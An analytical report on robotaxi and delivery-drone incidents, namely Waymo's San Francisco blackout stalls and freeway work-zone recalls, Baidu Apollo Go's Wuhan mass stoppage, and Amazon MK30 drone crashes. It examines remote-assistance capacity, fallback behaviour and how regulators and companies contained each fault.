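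Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that its cars were blocking emergency vehicles. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that he asked the company to clear its cars off the road and that it complied. The published accounts do not give the time of his call, so it is unclear whether the mayor or Waymo's own monitoring prompted the suspension.

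### How many cars stalled

Waymo reported 1,593 stops. The commission counts a stop when a car stands for two minutes or more and cannot proceed without outside help. One car could stop several times, so KQED and SFCTA both misread the figure when they reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

Waymo attributes some of these stops to ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour rather than to dark signals. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders moved two more.

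The 96% figure is a poor measure of the harm, because it counts a car that drove off after three minutes the same as one that blocked a junction for forty. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic. It also claimed at first that the number of stops was confidential, and released it only at the end of January.

### A management failure

Waymo attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests, and says it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. In the first days, several experts suspected instead that the blackout had knocked out the mobile network and cut the cars off from their assistants.

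Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo's timeline at least partly supports him, because almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension.

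The outage was also foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal vehicle safety regulator, told Axios that "California loses power all the time."

Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. One resident told Fortune that he had seen five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his flat. If three cars are stuck in a line, each waiting for approval, and an assistant answers the third car first, the answer is useless until the two in front have moved. By then the traffic may have changed enough for the third car to need a new answer. Someone has to find the car at the head of the jam and deal with it first, and Smith doubts that a system which handles each car separately can do this. More generally, he has seen poor methods across the industry for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and he warns that these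 can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would explain.

Smith wants a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. Under that standard, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not pause, is arguably level 3 rather than level 4.

### A worked example: how many cars can 20 assistants serve?

These hypothetical figures show why such a queue can form so suddenly. Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road, 20 assistants are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds. Each assistant can answer two requests a minute, so together they can answer 40.

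On a normal day, each car needs help once per hour of driving, and the fleet produces about 1,000 requests an hour. The 20 assistants can handle 2,400 requests an hour, so about eight of them are busy at any moment.

Then the signals fail, and each car needs help after every 5 minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 200 requests a minute, five times what the assistants can answer. But a waiting car sends no new requests, so the number of moving cars falls until they send only the 40 requests a minute that the assistants can handle. That number is 40 requests a minute × 5 minutes = 200 cars. The assistants are helping another 20, and the other 780 are waiting.

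At 40 answers a minute, a queue of 780 cars takes 19.5 minutes to clear. A typical car drives for 5 minutes, waits for nearly 20, gets 30 seconds of help, and drives for another 5.

To find the largest fleet that avoids this, take a car that never has to queue. It drives for 5 minutes and gets help for 0.5, so it occupies an assistant for 0.5 minutes out of every 5.5. One assistant can serve 5.5 / 0.5 = 11 such cars, and 20 assistants can serve:

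20 × (5 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 220 cars

With 220 cars on the road, 200 are driving and 20 are getting help. If the number on the road rises to 1,000, still only 200 are driving, and the extra 780 take up space at intersections without transporting anyone.

The same formula gives the limit for other request rates:

| Driving time between requests | Largest fleet 20 assistants can serve | In a fleet of 1,000: driving | Being helped | Waiting |
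|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2,420 | about 992 | about 8 | 0 |
| 24.5 minutes | 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 420 | 400 | 20 | 580 |
| 5 minutes | 220 | 200 | 20 | 780 |

The 1,000-car fleet reaches its limit when each car needs help about every 25 minutes on average, and the operator should start withdrawing cars before then. An alarm set at one request per half-hour of driving, twice the normal rate, would go off when about 16 of the 20 assistants were busy. Requests also arrive in clusters, so queues will form somewhat before the average reaches the limit.

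The alarm should track how often cars request help, because waiting times give little warning. They stay short while there is spare capacity and climb steeply once it runs out.

Withdrawing the cars late is also much slower, because a recalled car must cross dark intersections to reach the depot. On a 15-minute drive, a car will need help about three times, and the trip will take roughly an hour and a quarter when the queue for help is at its longest. At that stage it is better to send each car to the nearest legal parking space and collect it later. Waymo did something like this that night, telling its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back in waves.

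It is hard to tell how closely the example matches Waymo's situation. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant, compared with 50 in the example. But not every car is on the road at once, and assistants who normally help cars in other cities may be able to help in San Francisco.

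In early 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often their cars need help. All seven refused to answer, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, nobody outside a company can calculate when its assistants will be overwhelmed.

### What Waymo changed

An operator can prevent a queue like this by running fewer cars, adding assistants or reducing the number of requests. Waymo has mostly worked on reducing requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they need confirmation less often. In the example, reducing requests from one every 5 minutes to one every 25 would remove the queue with the same 20 assistants. Removing it through staffing alone would take 91.

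Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner. This nearly answers Koopman's criticism, provided someone has the authority to withdraw cars when the alert sounds. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had improved staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and begun to triage problems, but it gave no staffing numbers. City departments asked it to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, but its representative could not commit to that.

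The blackout marking and the new alert both concern dark traffic signals. An earthquake could fill the streets with rubble and crowds, and the cars would then face different problems. Koopman wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. In October 2025, two months before the blackout, Smith and Matthew Wansley, a professor at the Cardozo School of Law, proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in emergency simulations.

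Waymo resumed service on Sunday afternoon, when most of the power was back. On Tuesday it said the software update was still being rolled out. The cars therefore seem to have returned to the streets because the blackout had mostly ended, while the weakness remained. The company was relying on there being no second large blackout that week, though the risk of one was probably small.

### Wuhan: a hundred cars stop at once

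Police in Wuhan began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars blocking roads at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some passengers had noticed trouble earlier. A woman surnamed Zhou told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that she got into a car at about 8:30 and that it kept reporting a problem and advising her not to open the door. She said it stopped on an elevated road after just over ten minutes.

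The commonly cited figure of at least 100 stopped cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu has not given a number.

Another passenger, surnamed Lu, was stuck on the city's Third Ring Road with lorries passing on both sides. His video shows the car's emergency line repeatedly disconnecting his calls. He eventually reached customer service on another number and was told a specialist was coming. When nobody had arrived after nearly an hour, he called the police. Officers and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11 pm, after he had been there for almost two hours. Zhou waited an hour and a half for a specialist who never came before passing traffic police rescued her, and Apollo Go still charged her the full fare.

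FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) relays the account of a passenger who pressed the emergency button and got an answer within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and told the passenger to get out. The emergency line worked for some people and failed for others, which looks more like an overloaded call centre than a complete outage. A customer service agent who spoke to City News Service claimed to know nothing of a widespread malfunction.

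Passengers could open the doors, but on an elevated road with no pavement, they reasonably thought they were safer inside. Some reports nevertheless describe them as trapped.

The stalled cars led to several rear-end collisions, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), but police reported no injuries. Officers and company staff went from car to car to get passengers out and tow the vehicles away, and finished in the early hours of 1 April.

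### "System failure" and the lost connection

The police statement attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure" and said that the investigation was continuing. The term is too broad to identify the cause, since it could describe a crashed server, a faulty update or a broken network link.

Press reports have been more specific. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who inferred from so many cars stopping together that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. In July, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presented the lost connection to the cloud as fact, without naming a source.

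The best evidence for the theory comes from Baidu's own service. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause, and the agent who answered the other passenger gave the same reason. Automated messages and call-centre agents are weak sources for a root cause, but both explanations are consistent with Zhu's inference.

Baidu had still not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised on 2 April to make the findings public. On 18 August, Apollo Go updated its user terms to list network failures, communication outages, hacking and power cuts as known risks that passengers accept when they book.

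### Why a stop that is safe for one car can be unsafe for a hundred

An opinion piece on the Chinese news site Huanqiu defended the Wuhan cars, arguing that driverless cars should stop when they are unsure rather than force their way through, and that an occasional halt in which nobody is hurt is reasonable for a young technology. This is a good argument when only one car stops, because traffic flows around it. An assistant answers within a minute or a crew arrives soon after, and the car is cleared before it can cause much trouble.

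The argument assumes that cars fail independently. If one car in a thousand gets stuck each hour, a fleet of 1,000 has about one stuck car an hour, and a few assistants and a tow truck are enough. In a common-cause failure, a hundred or more cars get stuck at once, but the company has planned its staff and trucks for about one an hour.

In a mass stoppage, each car stands in the road for longer because it has to wait its turn for help. Suppose one stalled car normally blocks a lane for 10 minutes, but in a mass stoppage 100 cars block lanes for an hour each. The total time that stationary cars spend in live lanes, and so the opportunity for someone to drive into one, is then 600 times as great, even though there are only 100 times as many cars.

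The stalled cars also block the roads that tow trucks and police must use to reach them. Drivers who would have gone around one car find the next street blocked too.

The event that stops the cars often hampers the response too. The San Francisco blackout darkened traffic signals, cut power to Waymo's facilities and jammed the streets its cars needed to get home. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers on the first responders' hotline. More remote assistants would have helped there. In Wuhan, if the cars did lose their connection to the cloud, remote staff could not have sent them instructions, however many were on duty.

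A fleet therefore needs a fallback that works when every car uses it at once and nobody is available to help. At a minimum, a car whose sensors and brakes still work should leave the traffic lane before it stops. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars already do this, typically by pulling over, when they cannot reach an assistant in time.

Zhu likewise said that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. At least one of them probably could have. Lu told Wang that his car left the main carriageway once the emergency system finally responded, so it could apparently still drive. In Smith's terms, that car stopped in an attainable condition well short of the expected one. If every car in a fleet looked for a parking space at once, they would still disrupt traffic. Some elevated roads also have no shoulder, so a car might have to continue to the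 next exit, which requires software that can drive for several more minutes without outside help.

### Four months off the road

Reports conflict on when Apollo Go returned to Wuhan. Its customer service told Wang that operations had resumed within hours of the stoppage, and on 2 April TechNode wrote that the company had suspended service across the city but was gradually resuming it. Later evidence contradicts both. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story from 29 April, reported that the Wuhan service was still suspended while local authorities investigated. On 9 July, ifeng found most of the cars under covers in out-of-the-way car parks.

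By then, residents had posted videos of some Apollo Go cars back on the streets, a few with safety drivers, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). These cars were not necessarily taking passengers. ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported on August 3 that public bookings had resumed in three districts at the beginning of the month.

Most likely, the service was suspended from 1 April, cars returned to the road from early July, and partial public service resumed in August. FintecDaily describes the restart as limited to the outskirts, away from the busiest streets. In one district, users could order a car but waited a long time without getting one.

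Restarting in a small, quiet area is a sensible way to return a fleet to service, since a second failure would strand fewer cars, and on easier roads. But Baidu has not published what it repaired, so the public cannot verify that the same fault won't stop the cars again. Waymo, by contrast, restarted within a day and gave a fairly detailed explanation several weeks later.

The consequences in China went well beyond Baidu. In April, three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their own operations and tighten monitoring. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start test projects or enter new cities. Existing services could continue, and Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide said theirs were running normally. According to Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources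 for all of this, the national review ended in late June, and by 24 July some cities had gradually begun to issue permits again. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

A freeze of this kind pauses growth across a whole industry. It makes some sense if regulators suspect that other fleets share the weakness, because it limits how many cars each fleet could strand. It does nothing about the cars already on the road, and any action on those depended on the cities' reviews of themselves.

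A longer-lasting change is GB 44721-2026, a mandatory national safety standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles. Regulators approved it on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide compiled with the help of language models, whose author warns that it is not authoritative. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) confirms the scope and the starting date. The industry ministry had published a draft for comment in February, before the Wuhan stoppage, so the standard was not simply a reaction to that incident.

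Its most relevant rule, in the version sent for approval in June, requires a car to work out a reasonable response with its onboard system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to ifeng. The car may not leave the problem to remote staff. The final text also covers remote assistance, TechNode reports.

The rule's effect will depend on what counts as "reasonable". The Wuhan cars may well have stopped on their own when they lost their connection, and a lenient inspector could call that a local response. The rule would prevent a similar incident only if inspectors expect a working car to leave the traffic lane before stopping, and if they test what happens when many cars lose their connection at once.

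Shanghai has added more concrete duties for driverless cars in its testing and demonstration programme. According to the same guide, rules in force since 30 October 2026 require a company to send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes and to have one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. Even at one officer for every three cars, a fleet of 1,000 would need more than 300 officers on duty, far more than the 91 in the worked example, so a surge in requests would be unlikely to overwhelm them.

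But if the data link fails, only the 15-minute rule still helps. To meet it for a hundred cars scattered across a city, a company would need dozens of crews on standby and roads clear enough for the crews to get through.

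## Waymo on freeways, 2026: a fault that came back after the fix

On American freeways in 2026, Waymo's cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed and kept going, whereas the robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan had caused trouble by stopping. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April and again in May, then installed new software in June. By November its cars had entered closed lanes another eleven times.

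| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drove past ramp closure signs into a work zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Cars did the same in Phoenix five more times |
| 18 May | Seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more entries |

The spring entries come from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn entries come from later recall documents, which Rivers (2026) summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None of the 24 reportedly caused a collision or an injury. Road workers were most at risk because they rely on a closed lane staying empty.

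### The spring: two restrictions and a repair

Waymo had opened freeways to passengers in California only in November 2025. After the Phoenix entries, a company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. The seven entries in the Bay Area came a month later. Better information about closed ramps would not necessarily have helped these cars, because they drove between cones from the next lane, while the Phoenix cars had missed signs at the ramps. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that the trouble began where "the lanes were kind of all merging", according to The Washington Times (2026).

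On 19 May, the day after those entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving again. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) describes a nationwide halt to freeway rides.

Waymo told NHTSA that its software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. In the first case, the car detects the zone but enters anyway because it rates another hazard as worse. In the second, it enters because it has not recognised the zone. A repair for one fault may not fix the other, and Waymo did not identify in its filing which fault sent which car through the cones.

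The June software improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned works in advance and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a zone. Slowing down is probably the most robust of these changes, because it reduces the harm even when the car fails to stay out of a zone.

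### What a software recall is

In June, Waymo recalled the driving software in all 3,871 of its vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel. In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to the regulator of a safety defect, with a plan to fix it. When the defect is in software, the company can send the cars an update without returning them to a dealer. Waymo owns all of its vehicles, so it had no private owners to notify.

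A company in this position can install the repair before it files the recall notice. Waymo did so in December 2025, when it recalled software that let its cars move off too early after stopping for a school bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), every affected vehicle already had the new version. The delay between repair and notice was longer in an earlier recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, covered only software older than a release of 7 November 2024.

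Waymo began updating cars for the June 2026 recall on 16 June. In the version of the recall notice that NHTSA received the next day, Waymo promised to report again once it had deployed a remedy. It finished the updates on 29 June and filed an amended notice on 2 July.

The date of a recall notice is therefore a poor guide to when the danger began or ended. A completed update also doesn't prove that the problem is fixed. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update had failed, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

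### Containment by narrowing the operating domain

While it looked for a repair, Waymo ordered a partial stand-down rather than grounding its fleet. It took freeways out of the cars' operating domain, but the cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

Changing which roads the cars may use has a big advantage in the first days of an incident, because the operator only has to know where the fault appears, not what causes it. The operator can make the change for every car at once, without any car having to stop in traffic.

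Waymo had already used the method for floods. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and drove on. That day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at places and times with a high risk of flooding. It filed a recall for 3,791 vehicles on 6 May, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes these limits as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a final one.

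Freeways are easier to exclude than floods because they are fixed on the map, so the car's software can plan around them. Flooding depends on rain and drainage, so the operator has to predict which roads will be under water. If the forecast misses a flooded underpass, the car will still have the original fault in its software when it arrives there. To exclude a hazard that moves, an operator needs wide margins and will lose some service on days when nothing would have gone wrong.

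Even with the cars kept off freeways, some risks remain. Road crews also close lanes on city streets, and if the software has a general weakness with cones or signs, it will affect the cars there too. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, raises the case of police diverting a robotaxi onto a highway where it isn't allowed to go. The car would then have to violate either its operator's limit or the officer's instruction. A response plan has to specify in advance which one prevails, and what the car should do if it ends up on the excluded road.

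The restriction also makes some trips longer and more expensive for passengers. Freeways had shortened some trips on the San Francisco Peninsula that used to take 45 minutes or more, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The longer routes pass more junctions and pedestrians, so some of the risk moves to other roads. The restriction is still reasonable if the cars have a good record on city streets and a known, unrepaired fault on freeways.

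### Eleven more entries and California's order

Waymo told NHTSA in a filing that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, four days before it finished updating the fleet, but press reports date the return to late July. Waymo didn't mention passengers in the filing, so the June driving may have been without them, and public rides may have followed gradually a month later.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break while workers cleared debris from a crash ahead. In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind them. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned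 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

Three days after that, Waymo cars entered closed lanes three more times. In May, the company had restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area entries. This time its cars were evidently still using freeways four days after the Burlingame incident, and Waymo has not publicly explained the difference.

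On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. It called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restriction and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo said it had also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, which meant Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

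Waymo filed a new freeway recall on 19 November. According to Rivers, it covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. For now, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways, as it did in the spring. In a statement reported by Reuters and reprinted in Claims Journal, Waymo attributed the entries to unusual circumstances and said it was still working on a remedy.

The fault may not be exactly the same one. The June software could have corrected how cars handled the closures they met in spring and still failed with other layouts. The difference hardly matters to a road crew, but it is important to Waymo because a repair matched too closely to past incidents will keep failing on new ones.

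### The recall over police hand signals

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over how its cars behave at intersections where an officer or another emergency worker is directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had complied with an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing.

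A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a lorry normally assumes that the last instruction still applies. In the similar school-bus fault, the cars also stopped correctly and then moved off too early. In both situations, the car needs to keep following the instruction until someone withdraws it, even if something blocks its view.

Misreading an officer is more serious than most driving errors because hand signals are one of the ways people contain other incidents. When a crash blocks a road or a power cut turns off the traffic lights, safety depends on an officer directing traffic in the junction. The people working behind that officer take risks they would not take in moving traffic. Hogan points out that a robotaxi that gets past a traffic break could enter a road that workers or police think is effectively closed. He doubts it would hit anyone, since the cars are good at avoiding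 obstacles, but the workers are relying on the road being empty.

The same weakness can make a robotaxi's own incident harder to manage. If a car is blocking a fire engine, the quickest solution is often for a firefighter to wave it forward or tell it to stay put. If the car doesn't respond correctly, the firefighter has to find a hotline number and wait for someone to answer, or move the car by hand. An operator should therefore rank this kind of fault above others with a similar crash count.

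### An 82% reduction and an "imminent hazard"

Waymo has a strong safety record despite the DMV's finding. By its own analysis, over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, also reports Waymo's figures of 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse and 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians. If the freeway ban sends passengers back to human drivers, and those drivers do crash more often, the ban could lead to some injuries.

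The DMV's finding was much narrower, so both claims can be true. It concerned driverless cars in freeway work zones, where the same kind of event had recurred after Waymo tried to correct it.

Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over those miles and Waymo's cars had 180, which is 82% fewer. One more crash, in which a car enters a closed lane and injures a worker, would raise Waymo's total to 181 and lower the reduction to 81.9%, which still rounds to 82%. A hazard that matters a great deal to road crews barely changes the average, because cars meet closed freeway lanes on a tiny share of their miles.

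The entries did not change the figure, since none of them caused a crash. The data also stop in June, before the autumn entries. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that another reason for caution is that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. Many of those 270 million miles were driven by earlier versions.

The average is still good evidence against grounding the whole fleet, and it supports letting the cars continue on city streets.

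The DMV's case also lacks a failure rate. Waymo's cars entered closures eleven times in 40 days, but nobody outside the company knows how many closures they passed correctly in that time. Eleven failures in 1,000 encounters would be much more alarming than eleven in 100,000, though even that could still be too many with workers on foot. It would also help to know how often human drivers enter closed lanes. The DMV did not need these figures to act, because the entries had continued after a repair and the next one could have killed someone, but it will need them to judge whether the next repair is good enough.

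### What evidence the summer return needed

The amended June filing lists what Waymo changed and when it installed the changes, but it contains no test results. A return to service after a repeated failure calls for evidence on at least three points.

Waymo should have been able to say which of its two explanations applied to each of the 13 spring entries, and to show that the repaired software stayed out of the closed lane in those known cases. It could do this by replaying the sensor recordings in simulation and rebuilding some of the closures on a test track.

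To collect new cases, the company must drive past real closures with a specialist behind the wheel. These drives must cover different cities, day and night, and closures with ramp signs as well as cones and police cars. The company should set the number of encounters before it starts, so that it isn't tempted to stop when the results look good.

Waymo also needed a rule for reversing its return to freeways. If a single entry anywhere had automatically closed freeways to the whole fleet, Waymo would have acted in October, before the November incidents. Such a rule would sometimes suspend freeway service for a few days over a harmless event, but that would have been reasonable after 13 entries in April and May.

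### The rule of three

A simple formula helps with deciding how many encounters are enough. Let p be the chance that a car enters a closed lane when it meets one. If encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters in a row without an entry is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so:

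p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. When no events have occurred in n independent exposures, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the chance of an event per exposure. If the true chance were higher than that, n exposures would pass without an event less than one time in 20.

Suppose a fleet meets 4,000 freeway closures a month. These are invented figures:

| Encounters with no entry | Upper bound on the chance of an entry | Entries a month at that bound |
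|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 40 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 1 |

Three hundred encounters without an entry cannot rule out 40 entries a month once the whole fleet is back. To show that entries happen less than once a month, the operator needs 12,000 encounters without one, or three months of driving at full scale. A small group of test cars would take much longer. If one entry occurs in n encounters, the upper bound on the rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

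The calculation assumes that encounters are independent, but Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in clusters. Seven did so in the Bay Area on 18 May, and three did so at one closure on 5 November. When one car misreads an arrangement of cones, the next car with the same software will probably misread it too, so it is safer to count separate closures than individual cars. If ten cars pass each closure, 12,000 encounters may provide little more information than 1,200, and the bound for each new closure is then nearer 0.25%.

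The formula also assumes that future conditions will resemble those of the test. Suppose Waymo's cars had no entries in August and September (the published accounts don't include this figure). The formula would then give an upper bound of 1.5 entries a month, but there were eleven in the next 40 days, or about eight a month. Clustering could explain part of such an increase, as could more freeway trips or unfamiliar closures in autumn.

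A software update can have the same effect, since a new version may behave differently in a scene that the old one handled well. Strictly, each update that affects driving near closures sets n back to zero. Few companies could wait three months after every release, so it is more practical to rerun all the recorded closures on the new version, then release it to a few supervised cars before the rest. That shows whether the update has broken something that used to work, but not how the cars will handle a closure unlike any they have recorded.

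### The position in early December 2026

Driverless Waymos remain off freeways across the United States, and at the end of November Rivers reported that the company still had no final remedy. Its cars still provide more than half a million trips a week on city streets. Waymo is also testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which lets it collect the encounters it needs without relying on the software alone.

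To return in California, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain. The DMV will decide after reviewing that evidence. It has announced no timetable, and its public statement does not specify how many closures the cars must pass.

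## Amazon's delivery drones, 2024 and 2025: containment in the air

A robotaxi in trouble can stop and, at worst, block the road. A drone has to keep using energy to stay up, so cutting power to its motors, the bluntest of the stop categories used on the ground, makes it fall. In December 2024, an Amazon drone cut its own motors at 217 feet. A fall from that height takes about 3.7 seconds and ends at about 80 mph, ignoring air resistance.

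### Four fallbacks and what they need

A drone that cannot continue its flight has four usual fallbacks. It can hover, return to base, land nearby, or end the flight at once by cutting power or opening a parachute if it has one.

| Fallback | Battery | Position data | Clear ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | Drains fast, because the propellers carry the full weight | Enough to hold still in wind | None yet, but the drone must land before the battery runs out |
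| Return to base | Enough for the whole way back, including any headwind | A reliable position along the route | A free landing pad |
| Land nearby | Enough to reach the site and descend | Accurate height, and a view of the site | A patch without people, cables or cars |
| End the flight | None | Enough to know what is underneath | Empty ground wherever the aircraft may fall |

Hovering allows time to think but drains the battery power required for the next two options. Ending the flight works when everything else has failed, but it is the only irreversible option of the four.

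Amazon's current drone, the MK30, has six propellers, takes off vertically, cruises like an aeroplane and drops parcels from about 13 feet. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes the drone's main fallback, a "safe contingent landing". When the drone meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, or when several systems fail, it switches from forward to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands there. A recovery team then collects it. Flying home at cruising speed from the edge of its 7.5-mile range would take nearly seven minutes, which is a good reason for a damaged drone to land sooner.

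Testing this fallback is itself risky. In February 2025, Amazon staff at the company's closed range in Pendleton, Oregon, put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 hovering there. The test ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30, according to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator.

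### December 2024: two drones cut their motors in the air

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 dropped a parcel at a dummy house on the Pendleton range, flew back to its pad, and cut power to all six propellers while still 217 feet up. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. The fullest account is Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg story based on NTSB documents and three people who knew the programme.

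In that account, a software update had made the drones' lidars more prone to false readings in rain. A lidar measures height by timing how long a pulse of light takes to bounce back from the ground. A raindrop or dust particle near the sensor reflects the light sooner, which can make the ground seem much closer. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the update had increased the lidars' sensitivity, which would help explain why they picked up such faint reflections. The false readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the motors, as it would after landing on the pad.

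The evidence supports most of this chain. The NTSB's probable cause finding for one of the crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is that a recent software update produced an improper altitude indication, which led to a loss of engine power in flight.

Rain's role is less certain. The probable cause does not mention rain, and FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found none in the area that day, but Claims Journal attributes the rain explanation to the NTSB. A light local shower might go unrecorded in a weather report, and the published accounts do not settle the question. The answer affects the repair, because a filter designed for raindrops may not remove false readings with another cause.

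The evidence about the missing landing sensor comes from anonymous sources. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One source said the MK27 registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon's engineers left the switches off the MK30. Nobody outside the company knows why, though one source suggested that Amazon no longer planned to land in customers' gardens.

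Amazon called the story misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume the old sensors would have prevented the crashes. But its spokesperson also said the company had found ways to replicate "the removed sensors", so Amazon does not seem to dispute that it removed them. If the account of the MK27's voting rule is right, a false lidar reading alone could not have shut down its motors.

### The pause and the return to service

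Amazon kept delivering to customers in Texas and Arizona for another month. It may have had a good reason, since the drones in Oregon were testing a software upgrade that the delivery drones may not yet have had. On 17 January 2025, it paused commercial flights. Amazon told GeekWire that the crashes were not the primary reason. On its own site, it said it had paused because dust in the Phoenix area could interfere with an altitude sensor.

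Whichever problem prompted the pause, the weakness was much the same. Something in the air could cause a false altitude reading, which could shut down the drone's motors.

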